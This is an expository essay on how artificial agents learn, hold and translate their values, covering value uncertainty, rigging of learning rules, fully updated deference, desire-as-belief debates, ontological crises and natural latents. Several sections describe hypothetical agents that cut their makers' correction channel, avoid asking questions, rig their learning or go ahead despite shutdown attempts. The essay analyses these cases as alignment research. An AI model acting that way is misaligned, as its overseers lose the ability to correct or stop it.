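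The conflict would disappear if every self used the same fixed weights, such as equal weights for every year of life. Fernando would then get the same totals before and after retiring, unless he learned something new. But he would need a reason for those weights that both selves accept, and his retired self may not accept equal weights if he thinks his youthful ideals count for little. Fernando could edit himself now so that his weights never change, but he would have to use his present weights to decide which weights to fix.

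## An agent that is uncertain about its own values

Nothing in Fernando's situation could show him that his present weights are mistaken. A designer can give an artificial agent more basis for reflection by making its values something it can be wrong about. The agent then treats what to maximise as an open question and reflects to answer it.

### Averaging over candidate utility functions

Daniel Dewey proposed such an agent in *Learning What to Value* (2011). It has a pool of candidate utility functions, and a rule that gives each one a probability based on everything the agent has seen and done. It takes the action a with the highest value of

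Σₕ P(h, given a) × Σ_U P(U, given h) × U(h)

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, and P(U, given h) is the probability that U is the right utility function if that history occurs.

Suppose the makers of a factory agent want either paperclips or staples, and the agent thinks each equally likely. It has time to make 1,000 of either, but asking a technician which kind the makers want would take as long as making 10. If it guesses, it has an even chance of making the right kind, so it makes an expected 500 of the right kind. If it asks, it makes 990 of the right kind, so it asks.

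The inner sum depends only on the history, so we can give it a name:

U*(h) = Σ_U P(U, given h) × U(h)

U* assigns each history a fixed number. If the agent hears "staples", a history in which it makes 990 staples gets 990, and one in which it makes 990 paperclips gets 0. Dewey's agent is therefore an ordinary maximiser whose fixed utility function includes the rule for learning.

The theorem about realistic agents applies to U* as to any other utility function, so the agent has reason to protect its ability to learn. If someone offers to make it value only paperclips before it has asked, accepting is worth 500 and declining is worth 990. Everitt and colleagues similarly don't count it as self-modification when a program learns from experience which moves work best, because the program follows a single policy throughout.

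### An agent whose values someone overwrites

Now suppose the factory agent wants only paperclips, and its makers will overwrite its utility function if they turn out to want staples. The agent again thinks this is 50 per cent likely. Leaving the cable to its makers in place is worth 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 paperclips under its present function. Cutting the cable would use up 10 paperclips and leave it with 990, so the agent cuts it and can no longer learn from its makers.

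Dewey's agent would treat a message from its makers as evidence about what it already wants, while an agent certain of its values would treat the same message as a threat. Utility indifference would remove the second agent's reason to block the message, but would give it no reason to ask its makers anything.

A designer could build the second kind of agent by mistake while trying to build the first. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask first, which would settle the matter.

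By Dewey's method, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Without asking, the agent's best option is to cause three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. But suppose the designer's formula makes the agent score its future with its current probabilities instead of the ones it will have after hearing the answer. A cake then counts for only half, even after the agent has heard that cakes are right. Asking is now worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1, so the agent doesn't ask. Armstrong thinks the mistake is obvious in this example but easy to make in practice.

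### Choosing whom to ask

Even with the right formula, an agent can abuse its learning rule. U* is fixed, but the probabilities inside it depend on the history, which the agent's actions help determine.

Suppose the cake-or-death agent has worked out that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cakes and bake one, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, its learning rule leaves each of the two utility functions at 50 per cent probability, so killing three people has an expected utility of 1.5. It therefore avoids asking, even though it already knows the answer. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have made an effort to get someone to say "cake".

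*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning rule should have. The paper's reward functions play the same role here as utility functions over complete histories.

A learning rule is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines how probable each reward function is, so that the agent's actions can only help it find out which environment it is in. Formally, the probability of a reward function R must have the form

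P(R, given h) = Σ_μ P(R, given μ) × P(μ, given h)

where μ ranges over the possible environments. If no such formula fits the rule, the rule is influenceable.

A learning rule is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the reward function it expects to end up with. This means that the average

Σₕ P(h, given π) × Σ_R P(R, given h) × R

is the same for every policy π, from any point in the history onwards. Otherwise the rule is riggable.

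Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal that parent names. Becoming a banker is easier, so the banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1. The properties of this rule can depend on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child's belief | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
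| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | None, since either parent reveals the shared answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Determines whose answer counts, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Determines the career | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother because this gives a reward of 10 instead of 1. Suppose asking her reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But asking the father would have given 10 instead of 9 under the banker function, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function. The child knowingly chooses the action that is worse under both functions in order to end up with the easier function.

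Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable rule never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. They also prove that, for any riggable rule, exchanging or rescaling the reward functions in some way would lead the agent to accept one.

An unriggable rule can still have very bad results. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent receives a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the arrangement so that it receives the reward if its side loses. The chance that it will want white to win is 1/2 either way, so the rule is unriggable. But losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent reverses its goal.

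Armstrong had found the same weakness in a condition he called "conservation of expected ethics". Under this condition, no action may change the probability that the agent expects to give any value later. Van Fraassen's Reflection principle is a similar requirement for ordinary beliefs. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to "cake" and 1/2 to "death" as the right value. It can make three of one but only one of the other, and it doesn't yet know which is easier but will find out before it acts. It plans to make the easier one, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it learned that the harder one was right, it would expect only 1. It therefore avoids anyone who might tell it this, even though the news would leave the overall probability of "cake" at 1/2. Armstrong's stronger condition also rules out changes in what the agent expects to value *given* some fact, such as that cakes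 are easier to make.

### Learning what someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues tested these problems in a small gridworld. The agent could visit either parent, collect some money (worth 10 to a banker) or collect a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each move subtracted 0.1 from its reward. They treated the mother's answer as correct.

When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent went straight to the money without asking anyone. Its rule gave each career a probability of one half as long as it didn't ask, so it valued this plan at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, but the plan scored −0.1 by the correct function. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother and asked her, although it could already predict her answer. It scored 9.5 this way, but would have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money.

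Their remedy is to have the agent learn what someone *would have* said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. Suppose its makers tell it to maximise whatever reward function is in a certain envelope in an hour's time. The agent could then write that function itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the function the envelope would have contained if the agent had never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. In the gridworld, agents with this kind of rule went directly to the correct object in both cases, scoring 0.9 and 9.9.

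The remedy requires the designers to choose the default policy, and the agent to estimate events that never happened. Armstrong and colleagues also expect almost any learning process that people can modify as it runs to be riggable, so designers who want to avoid rigging have to settle a great deal in advance.

### Fully updated deference

If an agent is uncertain about what people want, it has a reason to let them correct it. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to its plan being worth 10 by the right utility function, and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the agent lets people who know the plan's value stop it when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent therefore leaves its off switch alone, and would give up as much as 4 units of utility to keep it working.

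But the agent can also learn by watching people. If p is its probability that the plan is good, deferring is worth 10 × (1 − p) more than going ahead. At p = 0.99 the advantage is only 0.1, so the agent will go ahead if waiting for permission would lower its utility by more than that. Once it has learned everything it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them.

This is the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as MIRI's response to the research programme of CHAI, Stuart Russell's AI alignment group at Berkeley.

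An agent that has correctly learned what people want should go ahead even if they try to stop it, since stopping it would be a mistake by their own standards. But designers mainly want an off switch for the case where the agent has learned the wrong thing. In the same article's example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. It has a reason to listen to people's opinions about colour, but their protests that they don't want the paperclips give it no information about the only thing it is uncertain of.

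It would help if the agent considered a wider range of hypotheses. Suppose it gives a 1 per cent probability to the hypothesis that people don't want the paperclips, and thinks a protest would be 100 times as likely if that were true. After seeing a protest, it would raise the probability to about 50 per cent. This works only if the agent's prior gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero.

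The post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* treats learning people's utility function as the easy step, because even a permanently misaligned agent would want to know it for instrumental reasons. Designers must also make the agent try to maximise that function. Uncertainty can make an agent cautious while it still has something to learn, but it can't correct for a set of candidate utility functions that omits the right one.

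### Wanting something because you believe it is good

Dewey's agent wants different things as its beliefs about the right utility function change. In *Desire as belief* (1988), the philosopher David Lewis argued against a simpler idea, that a rational agent wants something exactly as much as it believes that thing to be good. His target was the view, opposed to David Hume's, that beliefs about what is good rationally require matching desires.

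Let C(A) be the agent's degree of belief in a statement A, and V(A) how desirable it finds A, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let Å, pronounced "A-halo", be the statement that it would be good if A were true. A simple version of Lewis's argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that V(A) = C(Å), whatever else the agent believes. This is the desire-as-belief thesis.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. This assumption is called Invariance.
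3. If the thesis still holds after the agent learns A, then A's desirability is now C(Å, given A).
4. So C(Å, given A) = C(Å). In other words, A and Å must be independent.
5. An agent can start with beliefs that meet this condition and then break it by learning something else.

To see how step 5 works, let A be "the new machine makes plastic clips". Suppose the agent thinks A and Å are independent and equally likely to be true or false, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. It then learns that at least one of them is true. This rules out the case where both are false and leaves the other three at 1/3 each. C(Å) is now 2/3, but C(Å, given A) is still 1/2. The agent has updated correctly but can no longer satisfy the thesis, so Lewis rejected it.

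Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015). Lewis was using Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which desirability is usually taken to measure how welcome a piece of news would be. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, you won't be very excited to learn that you will. The desirability of A therefore moves towards a neutral value as A becomes certain, contrary to step 2.

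They still think the simple thesis is false, but for a different reason. Beliefs about whether something is good leave out how good it is. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob have fallen overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so by the thesis, saving her has a desirability of nearly 1. But saving both is about twice as desirable, so its desirability would have to be close to 2, and a probability can't exceed 1.

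*Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell, 2017) objects to step 5 instead. Campbell argues that if the thesis is true, C(Å) must equal the probability that something good happens given A. That probability is already conditional on A, so C(Å) can't differ from C(Å, given A). He concludes that Lewis was wrong to treat A and Å as two separate statements that could combine in four ways. Campbell acknowledges that Lewis could reply that there may be no such statement as Å, since Lewis had argued elsewhere that no single statement could always have a probability equal to a conditional one.

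### Moving the halo, or taking an expectation

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, accept Lewis's proof but point out that it keeps Å fixed while the agent's beliefs change. They suggest that what "good" refers to may depend on the agent's state of mind. On one such theory, "A is good" means "I approve of A", so the same words express a different statement when the agent's attitudes change. In the plastic-clip example, the probability of the old Å rises to 2/3, but the agent's desire now has to match the probability it gives the new Å, which might still be 1/2.

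Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy, because we can nearly always find *some* statement with the right probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that established moral theories provide statements that aren't chosen just to fit. For example, someone might hold that the right act is the one with the best results by the agent's own expectations, and those expectations change as the agent learns.

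Their reply creates a problem for an agent that wants to learn what is good. If "good" means "what I approve of now", the agent's later verdict is about what it approves of then, so it needn't correct the present one. Hájek and Pettit discuss a similar problem about disagreement between people. If I report my approval and you report your disapproval, we haven't contradicted each other. They suggest that we can still have something to discuss if we both assume that our minds work alike, because a difference between us would then suggest that one of us has made a mistake. An agent could make the same assumption about its later self, but it would need a reason to.

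Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that a rational person's desire for something should equal its *expected* goodness:

V(A) = Σᵢ i × P(Gᵢ, given A)

Here Gᵢ is the statement that the world is good to degree i. Suppose that, conditional on the machine making plastic clips, the agent gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the world being good to degrees 0, 4 and 10. Its desire for plastic clips should be 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.2. Saving two friends can be twice as desirable as saving one, because goodness now comes in degrees. Lewis's counterexample also fails, because learning "A or Å" doesn't change any probability conditional on A.

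Broome thinks both Hume's followers and their opponents can accept this formula. They disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is.

Bradley and Stefánsson point out that learning A doesn't change probabilities conditional on A either, so Broome's formula seems to bring back Invariance, which Jeffrey's theory rules out. They resolve this by letting the worlds in each Gᵢ change as the agent learns, much as Hájek and Pettit let Å change. But they trace the conflict to how Jeffrey's theory sets its scale, which keeps the neutral point fixed as beliefs change. The agent's ranking of worlds can stay the same throughout.

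Dewey's formula has the same structure as Broome's, since it averages across the candidate functions *how good* each history would be. It doesn't equate the utility of an act with the probability that the act is good, so Lewis's result doesn't show that value uncertainty is incoherent.

### Candidates on different scales

Any average over utility functions depends on their units. The factory agent's calculations gave a paperclip, if paperclips are what matter, the same value as a staple, if staples are what matter. This choice was arbitrary because the two functions have no common unit.

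Suppose the agent gives paperclips a probability of 0.6 and staples 0.4, and can't ask anyone.

| Plan | Paperclip utility | Staple utility | Expected utility | Expected utility if staple utilities double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Make staples | 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 |

Multiplying the staple utilities by any number above 1.5 reverses the choice, although it adds no information about what the makers want. Units also affect which way an agent will rig its learning. If we multiplied the doctor function by 20, the child would ask the father to get a reward of 20 instead of 10.

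One proposal is to rescale each function so that its worst available option scores 0 and its best scores 1. Making paperclips then scores 0.6 and making staples 0.4, whatever units we started with. But the result can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the agent could also melt down its existing paperclips, which would have a paperclip utility of −30 and a staple utility of 0. The paperclip scale now runs from −30 to 10, so making staples scores 30/40 = 0.75 on it. The totals are

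V(paperclips) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

V(staples) = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.85

V(melting) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0

The agent switches to staples because it could have done something terrible. A designer could prevent this by setting the scale from all possible outcomes instead of the available ones. But a function that counts paperclips without limit has no best possible outcome, so this method can't rescale it.

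The agent could avoid comparing scales by acting only on the most probable function. But it would then ignore how much was at stake, and its choices would depend on how its designers had divided up the candidates. If they split the paperclip function into one for metal clips and one for plastic clips, with a probability of 0.3 each, the staple function would become the most probable at 0.4.

The agent may also be uncertain which of these methods to use. If it tries to average over them, it needs a further rule, and it may be uncertain about that rule too, which can lead to a regress. Tarsney (2024), in *Metanormative regress*, tries to defend such higher-level rules against this problem. In practice, a designer can stop the regress by building in one method, but the agent's choices will then depend partly on a method it doesn't regard as open to question.

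### Preferences about preferences

People are often unsure what they value because they disapprove of some of their own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug and hates the craving. The addict has a *second-order* desire, a desire about which desires to have or act on. Frankfurt thought that being a person depends on caring about which of your desires move you to act.

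In *Preference among Preferences* (1974), Jeffrey asked how decision theory could represent this. His example was a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would rather have the opposite preference. In Jeffrey's theory, agents rank statements, so the smoker can rank "I prefer abstaining" like any other statement.

Suppose one utility function gives these values:

| | Smokes | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
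| Prefers smoking | 5 | 3 |
| Prefers abstaining | 0 | 10 |

While the smoker prefers smoking, smoking has a utility of 5 and abstaining has a utility of 3. If the smoker preferred to abstain and did so, the utility would be 10. Taking a pill that reduces utility by 2 and has an even chance of reversing the preference has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 5.5. This is more than the 5 from smoking without the pill, so the smoker should take it. Expected utility theory can therefore represent second-order preferences, as long as the outcomes include facts about what the agent prefers. The theorem about realistic agents does not cover such utility functions, so the smoker can have a reason to change a preference for its own sake.

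When the pill works, the smoker moves from the top row of the table to the bottom one, but the four numbers that make up the utility function stay the same. Representing the craving this way makes it another fact about the world and leaves the agent with a fixed utility function, as Dewey's formula did with uncertainty.

Some higher-order judgements are harder to express. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a framework by Bradley and Christian List that separates factual statements from statements about value. It can express that rain tomorrow would be good, but not that it would be good if rain were good. This restriction helps it avoid Lewis's argument. The framework can still describe Jeffrey's smoker, since what someone prefers is a psychological fact, but it cannot describe someone who wishes that smoking were *actually* better than it is.

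The numbers also leave out part of what Frankfurt cared about. One smoker might want to lose the craving because it seems alien to the person they want to be, and another only because an insurer charges more to people who crave cigarettes. Both could have the same four utilities and make the same choices, but only the first rejects the craving as not truly their own.

An agent that tried to learn either smoker's values from what they bought would see only the top row of the table, in which smoking beats abstaining by 5 to 3, and might order them more cigarettes. To discover the 10, it would have to find out how the smoker ranks a life they aren't yet living.

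## What a utility function means after the agent's picture of the world changes

Dewey's factory agent didn't know which utility function was right, but it could calculate every candidate. An agent can also have a single utility function but no longer know how to apply it, because it has changed its model of the world.

Suppose an agent values gold. In its first model, the world consists of substances such as gold, iron and water, and its utility is the number of kilograms of gold. It then learns atomic physics. The new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and it predicts everything better than the old one, but it has no entry for "gold". If the agent's program looks for that entry, it may crash, or it may find zero kilograms of gold in every possible future and so rate every action the same.

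This case is easy to repair, because every gold atom has 79 protons and the agent can count such atoms. If it valued diamond, it would have to count carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. But even for gold, the agent or its designer has to supply the rule "treat atoms with 79 protons as gold", because neither the old utility function nor the new model contains it.

Jade is harder, because chemists found that the name covers two minerals, nephrite and jadeite. Suppose an agent values jade, which its old model describes as a tough green stone that takes a polish, and every piece it has handled was nephrite. It can now mine either 10 tonnes of nephrite or 15 tonnes of jadeite. It should mine the jadeite if anything that fits the old description counts as jade, but the nephrite if only the mineral it has handled counts. Its old utility function doesn't settle this, because its old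 model had only one kind of jade.

Sometimes nothing in the new model corresponds to the old concept. Many scientists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric, and an agent that valued caloric would find no such fluid in modern physics.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an ontological crisis, where an agent's "ontology" is the model it uses to describe its environment. According to LessWrong's *Ontological crisis*, an artificial agent in such a crisis might lose its grip on the world and become harmless, or it might reinterpret its preferences in a dangerous way that nobody notices until something goes wrong.

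### Why the theorems on goal preservation don't help

The theorems on goal preservation use utility functions defined over histories of the agent's actions and observations. A new theory of physics doesn't change those histories, since the agent's camera records the same pixels whatever the agent believes about atoms. The old function still assigns a utility to every history, so the agent can use it to judge any edit.

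A designer could therefore avoid ontological crises by defining utility in terms of observations alone. AIXI is an example, because it maximises a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate, as the chess agent does when it tampers with its interface.

The theorems don't help an agent that values gold itself. A realistic agent would judge any edit to its utility function by its present one, which isn't defined for futures described in terms of particles. The agent could keep the instruction "count the gold" unchanged forever and still have nothing to guide its choices. It could refuse to adopt the new model, but it would then predict the world less accurately and probably find less gold.

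De Blanc suggests that, before switching the agent on, designers could translate its utility function into every model it might adopt. The agent would then have a complete utility function, and the theorems would apply again. But they imply that the agent would have a reason to protect the designers' translation rule even if the rule was bad.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc proposes a way to translate a utility function automatically when both models have a finite number of states:

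1. For each model, write down a matrix Tˣ for every action x, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Write down another matrix, A, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Both models must have the same actions and observations.
2. Look for a mapping φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a mapping φ⁻¹ that does the same in the other direction. The second needn't be an exact inverse of the first.
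3. Measure how well each model can stand in for the other. To predict an action in the new model, we can translate the new state into old ones with φ, apply the old dynamics, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The combined matrix φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should therefore be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The observations should match too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.
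4. Choose the φ and φ⁻¹ that make the total mismatch as small as possible.
5. Carry the utilities across. The utility of a new state s is the average utility of the old states it maps to:

U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r, given s) × U₀(r)

The mismatch between two probability distributions P and Q is their Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P(i) × log(P(i)/Q(i)). It is zero if P and Q are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under P.

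In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program started from random points and searched for the best mapping. The table shows the best result from ten runs. The last column is an added example, in which the four old locations have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

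| New location | Old location it maps to | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if old locations score 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should still walk to the right end, as most people would expect. The middle of the corridor translates less well between the two models. If we map the new model's third location to the old model and back, we return to it only about 28 per cent of the time.

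The ends of this corridor look different, which helps determine the mapping. Without such differences, several mappings can be equally good. Suppose an agent wants a coin in a sealed box to show heads. It can flip the coin or wait, and it never sees inside. Its new model describes the coin's atoms and has two states, P and Q. Flipping the coin swaps P and Q, just as it swaps heads and tails, and waiting changes nothing. The agent can match P with heads and Q with tails, or P with tails and Q with heads. Both mappings have a mismatch of zero, but the first gives P a utility of 1 and the second gives it 0.

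A compromise that matched each new state half with heads and half with tails would have a mismatch of 8 bits, so the method favours either extreme over it. The designers could break the tie by telling the agent which state the coin starts in under each model, but de Blanc's measure compares only the structure of the models and does not use the agent's beliefs about where it is.

Even in the corridor, the program found several mappings that no small change would improve, so an agent's values might depend on where its search began. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also matches things by how they behave, which may have little to do with why anyone valued them. If jadeite and nephrite both behave as the old model predicted for jade, the method will count both as jade, even though a collector who wanted the stone that ancient Chinese carvers used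 would want only nephrite.

### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong considers an agent whose new model of the world makes finer distinctions than its old one. An extension of the agent's utility function to the new model has to agree with the old function wherever the old model applied. Armstrong says the function *splinters* if it has several natural extensions that disagree, or no natural extension.

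Suppose the paperclip agent learned its goal in a factory where every clip was metal and held paper. "Count the metal clips" and "count the clips that hold paper" gave the same number there. The agent then learns to make plastic clips, and metal clips too small to hold anything. It can choose one of three production runs:

| Production run | Metal clips | Clips that hold paper | Average | Minimum |
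|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steel clips | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Plastic clips | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Microscopic metal clips | 1,000,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 0 |

If the agent averages the two functions with equal weight, it will make a million useless specks. Armstrong suggests that an agent should ask people for guidance when its goal splinters, or become more conservative. One conservative rule is to maximise the lowest score that an option gets on any plausible extension, which leads the agent to make ordinary steel clips. The agent can't use this rule to choose between options if every one of them scores zero on some extension, as would happen if the factory ran out of steel.

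Without the word "natural" in Armstrong's definition, every utility function would splinter at once, because "count the metal clips, except any made after next Tuesday" also agrees with everything the agent has seen. Armstrong therefore considers only extensions with a simple definition, but he acknowledges that he hasn't made "simple" precise.

Armstrong also found that a series of small changes can hide an ambiguity. Suppose the agent's first model records only what objects are made of. "Count the metal clips" is then the obvious goal, and it still seems obvious after the agent leaves the factory and later starts recording whether clips hold paper. If the agent had recorded both features from the start, it would have noticed that its training didn't show which one mattered. He recommends comparing each new model with the original training situation, not just with the previous model.

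### Rescuing a utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should by default value that instead. Its example is a species that values warmth in the outside world for its own sake. When scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, some members of the species despair, believing that the universe contains only moving particles and no heat. According to Arbital, they should conclude that the particles' motion *is* heat, and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters.

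Physics doesn't settle this claim, because it is about what to value. Consider three agents. One is confused and hasn't decided what to do about heat, another has stopped caring about heat, and a third values disordered motion. The last two are both reflectively consistent, since neither wants to change, so the confused agent can't use coherence to choose which of them to become. Arbital appeals instead to the agent's existing intuitions, on the grounds that it would be strange to end up valuing nothing just because the world's basic parts didn't match the agent's first picture of them.

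That appeal works on people, who still like warmth when their theories fail. It wouldn't work on a program with no intuitions beyond its utility function. If that function returned zero for every future, the program would have no reason to look for a replacement.

Some rescues are more complicated. If the species had also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers, it would have to decide whether to keep valuing both kinds of heat. If someone had adopted the explicit theory that caloric made warmth good, they could look for the modern thing most like a fluid, perhaps electricity, and value that. Or they could go back to the feelings they had before they adopted the theory, and attach those to the motion of particles. Arbital describes going back as more appealing when a theory rested on a factual mistake, and treats the belief that goodness is whatever God commands the same way.

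It is less clear what to do with theories that didn't rest on a mistake. Alice believes in private property and then learns that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could keep her theory and ignore the atoms, or start again from her feelings about ownership and fair reward. Arbital gives arguments on both sides. Many people's moral theories are arbitrary or cruel, which is a reason to start again. But people may have reached some of their best principles, such as opposition to slavery, partly through false religious beliefs, and starting again might lose those principles. The choice could therefore change someone's extrapolated values.

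### The same problem in people

Wei Dai argued in 2012 that people face ontological crises too. In everyday life we divide the world into ourselves, other people and inanimate matter, and our values seem to depend on those categories. We think of pain as something a person has, and a selfish person only has to favour whatever their model labels "me". Physics contains no such labels, so an agent whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

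According to Dai, people usually cope by keeping the everyday model and using physics only when they need a better prediction. A doctor can use chemistry to choose a painkiller without deciding which movements of particles constitute pain. Dai thinks this is clever but doubts it would work in a future where people could copy or merge their minds.

Suppose a selfish person has made an exact copy of themselves and can take either 10 dollars for the original or 6 dollars each for the original and the copy. They should take the first option if "me" means the original body, and the second if it means everyone with their memories and character, since those people would get 12 dollars in total. They never had to choose between these meanings before the copy existed, because both picked out the same person.

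Dai is less confident than Arbital that our values will survive such changes. Evolution put our everyday model of the world together piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to translate values that depend on it into a new one, and some nihilism might then be justified. One reader replied that people today don't face a crisis of this kind. Dai gave the pain of foetuses and animals as present examples, and the reader answered that moral significance could increase by degrees. That is a reasonable way to handle a vague boundary, but someone weighing a small risk to an animal against a large benefit to a person still needs to know how much moral significance each has.

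### Natural latents

If the old concept survived in every good model, translation would be easy. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when this is certain to happen. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different *latent variables*, meaning quantities that a model uses to account for what the agent observes. A latent variable is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

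- Mediation: once an agent knows the variable, neither part of the world gives it any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: an agent can work out the variable from either part alone.

Suppose the two parts are lengths of wire from the same coil. An agent can identify the alloy from either length, and once it knows the alloy, the scratches on one length give it no information about the scratches on the other. The alloy is therefore a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's example is temperature, which an agent can measure in any small region of a gas at equilibrium.

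They proved that if one agent's variable is natural, the other agent can always calculate it from any variable of its own that satisfies mediation. That variable has to account for everything the two lengths of wire share, including the alloy.

They also proved the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. The other agent's variable could be a complete description of the first length, which accounts for everything the two lengths share, or a complete description of the second. A variable that the agent can calculate from either description alone must satisfy redundancy.

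Both results still hold approximately if their conditions hold approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Seeing the second batch leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias will have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

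When an agent changes its model, the calculation from the new variable to the old one serves the same purpose as de Blanc's φ. If the paperclip agent values clips of a certain alloy, it can work out the alloy from its new description of the wire and apply its old utility function to the result. But natural latents don't always exist, and an agent may value something that isn't one, such as the pattern of scratches on a particular clip. The two models must also agree about the relevant parts of the world, but agents often adopt a new model because the old one made wrong predictions. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to make their concepts compatible with future theories, at least where the present theory predicts correctly.

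### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* deals with whole systems of concepts. Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) using the example of an information desk where visitors may ask several questions at once. The clerks keep their information in notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions, and fetch every notebook tagged with any question a visitor asks. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerks fetch as little text as possible.

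In an example from *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a coin toss determines whether the topic is animals or tools, and three more tosses each choose one of two words on that topic. If each notebook contains one complete word, it needs 2 bits, so a question about two words takes 4 bits, even though the two words contain only 3 bits of information between them because they share a topic. If the clerks keep the topic in a notebook tagged with all three questions, each word needs only 1 more bit, and the same question takes 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 bits. It is therefore useful to treat the topic as a separate concept.

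A condensation is perfect if the clerks never fetch more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that two approximately perfect condensations of the same data must have approximately corresponding concepts. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes stronger conditions under which the concepts match one to one. Under weaker conditions, a few concepts in one system are enough to work out each concept in the other. Eisenstat says such theorems are provable but doesn't give full statements or proofs there, and he is still looking for less artificial examples that meet the conditions.

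Demski points out that some data have no condensation that is even approximately perfect, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation the clerks must do. Demski still hopes the theory will help researchers define agency and corrigibility in terms that still apply after a change of model.

There is little experimental evidence so far. Kirchner scored features extracted from small language models and from artificial data with known concepts. On the artificial data, one common method of extracting features got 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score. But Kirchner didn't test whether two systems with good scores would contain the same concepts, as they would have to for an agent to carry its values from one to the other.

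Eisenstat's theorem also compares two descriptions of the same data, but an agent usually changes its model because it has learned something new. Chemical tests gave the jade agent data its old model never had to explain. A good condensation of the new data might include one concept for nephrite, another for jadeite and a third for what they have in common. The agent would still have to decide which of the three it had valued all along.

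## Formal procedures for extrapolating values

The simplest case of extrapolation is an agent whose utility function, unlike the jade agent's, leaves nothing open. Suppose the paperclip agent's function gives every possible history a number, contains no conflicts and uses only terms that the agent fully understands. If the agent learns every fact and thinks for a million years, it will change its mind about how likely each history is and find better plans, but each history will keep the same number. If it also has no wish to be different, reflection gives it no reason to change its function, so extrapolation returns the function it started with.

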